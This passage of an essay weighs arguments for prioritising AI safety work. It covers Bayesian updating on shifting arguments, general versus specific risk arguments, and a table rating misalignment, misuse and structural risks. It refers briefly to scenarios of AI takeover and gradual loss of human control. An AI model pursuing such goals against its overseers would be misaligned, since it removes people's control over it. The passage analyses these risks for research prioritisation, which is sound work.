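Dai and Ngo also disagreed about how to weigh the evidence. Dai said that some people would change their arguments even in a field that really was important, so the changes would count against AI safety only if there were more of them than one would expect in such a field. He did not think there were. Ngo replied that the expected amount was "not a special point". He had found more changes than he had thought there were, so he had become slightly less confident. A drop in his opinion of the original arguments from "absolutely incredible" to "very very good", for instance, would be enough to do that.

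Neither of them stated the whole rule. To know how much to update, a person has to compare how likely the pattern is if the concern is sound with how likely it is if the concern is unsound:

new odds = old odds × P(pattern | sound) / P(pattern | unsound).

Suppose someone starts with a 50% probability that the concern is sound, or odds of 1 to 1. They think a field would show this pattern with a probability of 0.6 if its concern were sound and 0.8 if it were unsound. Their new odds are 0.6 to 0.8, or 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%.

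On these figures, Dai is right that the pattern is unsurprising in a field whose concern is sound, and Ngo is right that it should still lower confidence. If both probabilities were 0.6, the pattern would not be evidence either way, even if Ngo had expected far fewer changes. Someone who started with low confidence, say 10%, would drop only to 7.7%, which would rarely affect what they chose to work on.

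The two probabilities are hard to estimate. A sound concern about a technology that nobody has built yet will probably be reformulated several times, especially if the technology turns out differently from what people expected, but an unsound concern will also need new arguments whenever critics refute the old ones. Looking at how the reasons changed is more helpful than counting the changes.

In another discussion, one skeptic argued that if the old arguments had worked, later ones would mostly have refined them. The skeptic counted inner misalignment as a refinement, because it divides the old problem of giving a machine the right values into two parts, but could not find Christiano's gradual loss of control in Bostrom's account. Another participant replied that describing a problem Bostrom left out does not show that his own arguments were unsound. That reply is correct, but it does not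 explain cases in which researchers stopped believing one of Bostrom's premises.

The conclusion also changed somewhat. Bostrom had presented catastrophe as a plausible default outcome. In August 2019, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Shah guessed there was roughly a 90% chance that advanced AI would *not* cause human extinction by working against people, even without further work by those most concerned about the long term. That is hard to reconcile with the suspicion that researchers were protecting a fixed belief about the size of the danger. But the belief that AI safety deserves priority survived this large drop in the estimated risk. This may be reasonable, because a 10% chance of extinction would justify a great deal of work. It also means that critics have to lower the estimate a long way before anyone changes their priorities.

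More recently, some people concerned with the long-term future have shifted their attention from AI takeover to the danger that a few humans will use AI to gain extreme power. One reason they give is that alignment looks more promising than they expected. The work they recommend changed along with their reasons, which is a better sign than new reasons for the same work.

Motivated reasoning does affect some believers. In *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk*, someone who had hoped to work on AI safety attributed most of their belief to self-aggrandizing motivated reasoning, misleading language and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one hears. The author also suggested that the chance of safety work being effective was below 10⁻⁵⁰, but admitted that the draft defending this figure was very rough. The chance of a mistake in any such calculation is far greater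 than 10⁻⁵⁰, so the figure is no more trustworthy than the estimates the author rejected. The account also covers only one person's motives, and a claim can be true even if someone believes it for bad reasons.

The length of a catalogue also depends on who has been writing. People who find the arguments unconvincing usually work on something else, and few spend years developing their objections. A skeptic with twenty pieces of evidence may therefore debate someone who has collected fifty, even if just as much evidence exists for the skeptic's side. This is a good reason to ignore the number of entries in a catalogue, but it doesn't weaken any particular entry.

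### General and specific arguments

Clarke, who worked on the survey, placed arguments on a range from general ones, which give little detail about how AI will cause harm, to specific ones, which describe a complete scenario. Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* falls in between. Its argument is specifically about AI takeover, and parts of it would no longer apply if researchers abandoned machine learning, but it does not depend on a particular account of how the takeover happens.

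Clarke thought that confusing general arguments with specific ones led people to bad conclusions. He had heard critics reject the whole case because researchers disagreed about which scenarios were plausible, when such disagreement counts only against specific arguments. The distinction also affects which projects people should support. If the best arguments are general, a wide range makes sense, while a strong argument for one scenario would justify concentrating on that scenario.

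He thought the strongest available case was fairly general, like the one in Holden Karnofsky's "most important century" series, which argues that AI could make this century the most important in history. He regretted that introductory courses usually presented something more specific, such as the alignment problem or even a misaligned superintelligence that improves itself.

Shah agreed that a general argument was the most likely to be correct, because "AI will cause some catastrophe" must be at least as probable as "AI will cause this particular catastrophe". But he said people learn very little from such arguments about how to solve the problem. For example, people who knew only that the climate was in trouble, probably because of human activity, wouldn't know what to do about it. Once they learned that greenhouse gases were warming the Earth, they could reduce emissions, remove the gases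 from the air or look for another way to cool the planet.

Clarke replied that people first need a reason to care, and should hear the strongest one. They can learn about specific dangers and possible solutions afterward. If they hear about these too early, they might dismiss the whole subject because one scenario seemed far-fetched.

Shah answered with an imaginary conversation. Alice, a safety researcher, tells Bob that people may well build AGI within a century and that its impact would be huge. Bob is convinced, and concludes that AGI must not discriminate against people of color and that armies must not use it, because every other country would then have to use it too and wars would become far more devastating. Alice is glad that he agrees. When he asks how to help, she tells him to study how AI can learn from human feedback, so that it doesn't pursue unintended goals, and Bob does so.

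Shah thought Alice had tricked Bob into this work without persuading him it was worth doing. Bob's own reasons would have led him to something else, such as campaigning against military AI. Alice gave him a reason to care about one problem and then told him how to work on another. Shah compared this to a "motte and bailey", in which someone defends a modest claim and then acts as if they had established a more ambitious one.

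Clarke agreed that Bob should work on the problem that convinced him. But he had used "general argument" to mean one that did not point to any particular kind of work. Someone persuaded by such an argument would still have to think carefully about what was likely to go wrong and how to prevent it. Shah accepted this, and had already said that general arguments can motivate people to look for specific ones. The two largely agreed in the end that a general argument can justify investigating AI, but that each research program needs a further argument to justify it.

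Another commenter doubted that anyone could yet make the further argument with much confidence. Even Clarke's example of a highly specific argument referred to *What failure looks like*, whose two scenarios leave many details unspecified. The commenter thought a lack of agreement was holding back many projects, because nobody knew which part of the problem was most urgent.

A general argument may also be hard to refute because it is vague. Garfinkel, posting as bgarfinkel, observed that people who study existential risks tend to worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyze. Suppose people first hear of ten such risks and reasonably give each about a 10% chance of leading to disaster, but only one is real. If researchers can study nine of them properly and find nothing wrong, the estimates for those nine fall to nearly zero, while the estimate for the one nobody can study stays the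 same or rises. If all ten are too difficult to study, every estimate stays at 10%, and nine of the risks are false alarms. A risk may therefore stay near the top of a list because it is serious or because nobody knows how to investigate it.

### How far each argument goes

Bob's mistake is possible with any argument in the catalogues. Each might show that AI is dangerous, that people should do more work on AI in general, or that they should do technical research on alignment, and each conclusion needs more support than the one before it. These ratings are judgments based on the premises and objections discussed so far.

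| Argument | Case for concern | Case for AI work in general | Case for technical alignment work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned superintelligence | Moderate | Moderate | Strong if the premises are true |
| Misalignment in ordinary machine learning | Fairly strong | Strong | Strong |
| Misuse | Strong, less so for extinction | Strong | Weak |
| Structural risk | Strong, less so for extinction | Strong for policy | Weak by itself |
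| Moral or philosophical error | Moderate | Moderate | Weak, except for AI that reasons well about values |
| Large impacts | Strong | Moderate | None by itself |

Misaligned superintelligence would make alignment research essential, because better laws and institutions would not give such a machine safe goals. It is uncertain whether this situation will arise, since the argument depends on both a sudden jump in AI capabilities and an AI that pursues large-scale goals. For someone who thinks a jump is unlikely, the case for alignment work depends heavily on their estimate of its probability.

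Misalignment in ordinary machine learning is a better foundation for the case, because it doesn't depend on a sudden jump in AI capabilities and researchers can already study it. Even someone who expects people to correct the problem in time has a reason to support alignment research, because people would rely heavily on that research to correct it.

The misuse argument mainly supports work on security and access to AI, not alignment. Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute goes further in *ASI existential risk* (2025). He argues that the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would give people and the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, whether or not a machine ever escapes human control. He thinks many people find a rogue machine implausible and so mistakenly dismiss existential risk altogether. Separating the arguments is a good way to correct that mistake.

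Nielsen also argues that much well-intentioned alignment research speeds progress toward catastrophic capabilities. If so, someone very worried about AI could have a reason to oppose some of this research. The strength of that reason depends on how much the research makes AI more powerful or easier to sell, and on how much it reduces the danger from misaligned AI. Someone who thinks misalignment is unlikely will see little benefit to weigh against the faster progress.

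Structural risk gives a good reason to work on treaties and regulation, but technical research helps only in limited ways, for example by making safe systems cheaper so that companies lose less by using them. The most serious structural scenarios involve war between great powers, and as Adamczewski noted, it is not always clear why that danger is specific to AI. Structural work can still be unusually valuable if competition contributes to several other dangers. In the earlier example with three independent routes, halving the risk from one lowers the total from 27% to 23%. If the routes share a premise with a 50% probability, halving the probability of that premise lowers the total from 24% to 12%.

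The stakes of moral and philosophical error are as high as those of any of the other risks, but it is less clear what anyone should do about it now, and most alignment research would not help.

The argument from large impacts is the most likely to be correct, but it does not show that anyone can influence the outcome. On its own, it supports research into what could go wrong, but not stronger recommendations. In the interview by Lempel and colleagues, Garfinkel worried that the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find the most useful ways to do good, was presenting AI as the most important problem by a huge margin, and that people might conclude they should give up other good work to switch into it. He wanted much better analysis of the arguments before he would feel comfortable recommending this.

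The changes in the arguments matter more for particular research programs than for the overall concern. The skeptic who questioned the new arguments pointed out that ten years earlier almost nobody had predicted deep learning in a way that would have helped make it safer. Some early safety researchers had studied how an AI could keep its goals stable while rewriting itself, and the skeptic had the impression that few people outside MIRI still worked on this. The skeptic expected most useful safety work to happen once people were building the relevant systems. Another researcher replied that mistaken ideas can be necessary steps, and that people may have had to take utility functions seriously before they could see what was wrong with them.

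Both points favor research that would remain useful under several different assumptions about AI. To make such research easier to identify, Ngo asked in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* for more detailed descriptions of how people would deploy AI and what could then go wrong. He also wanted each research agenda to state which problem it addresses and which assumptions must hold for it to succeed. With that information, Bob could have checked whether Alice's project was relevant to the reasons that had convinced him.
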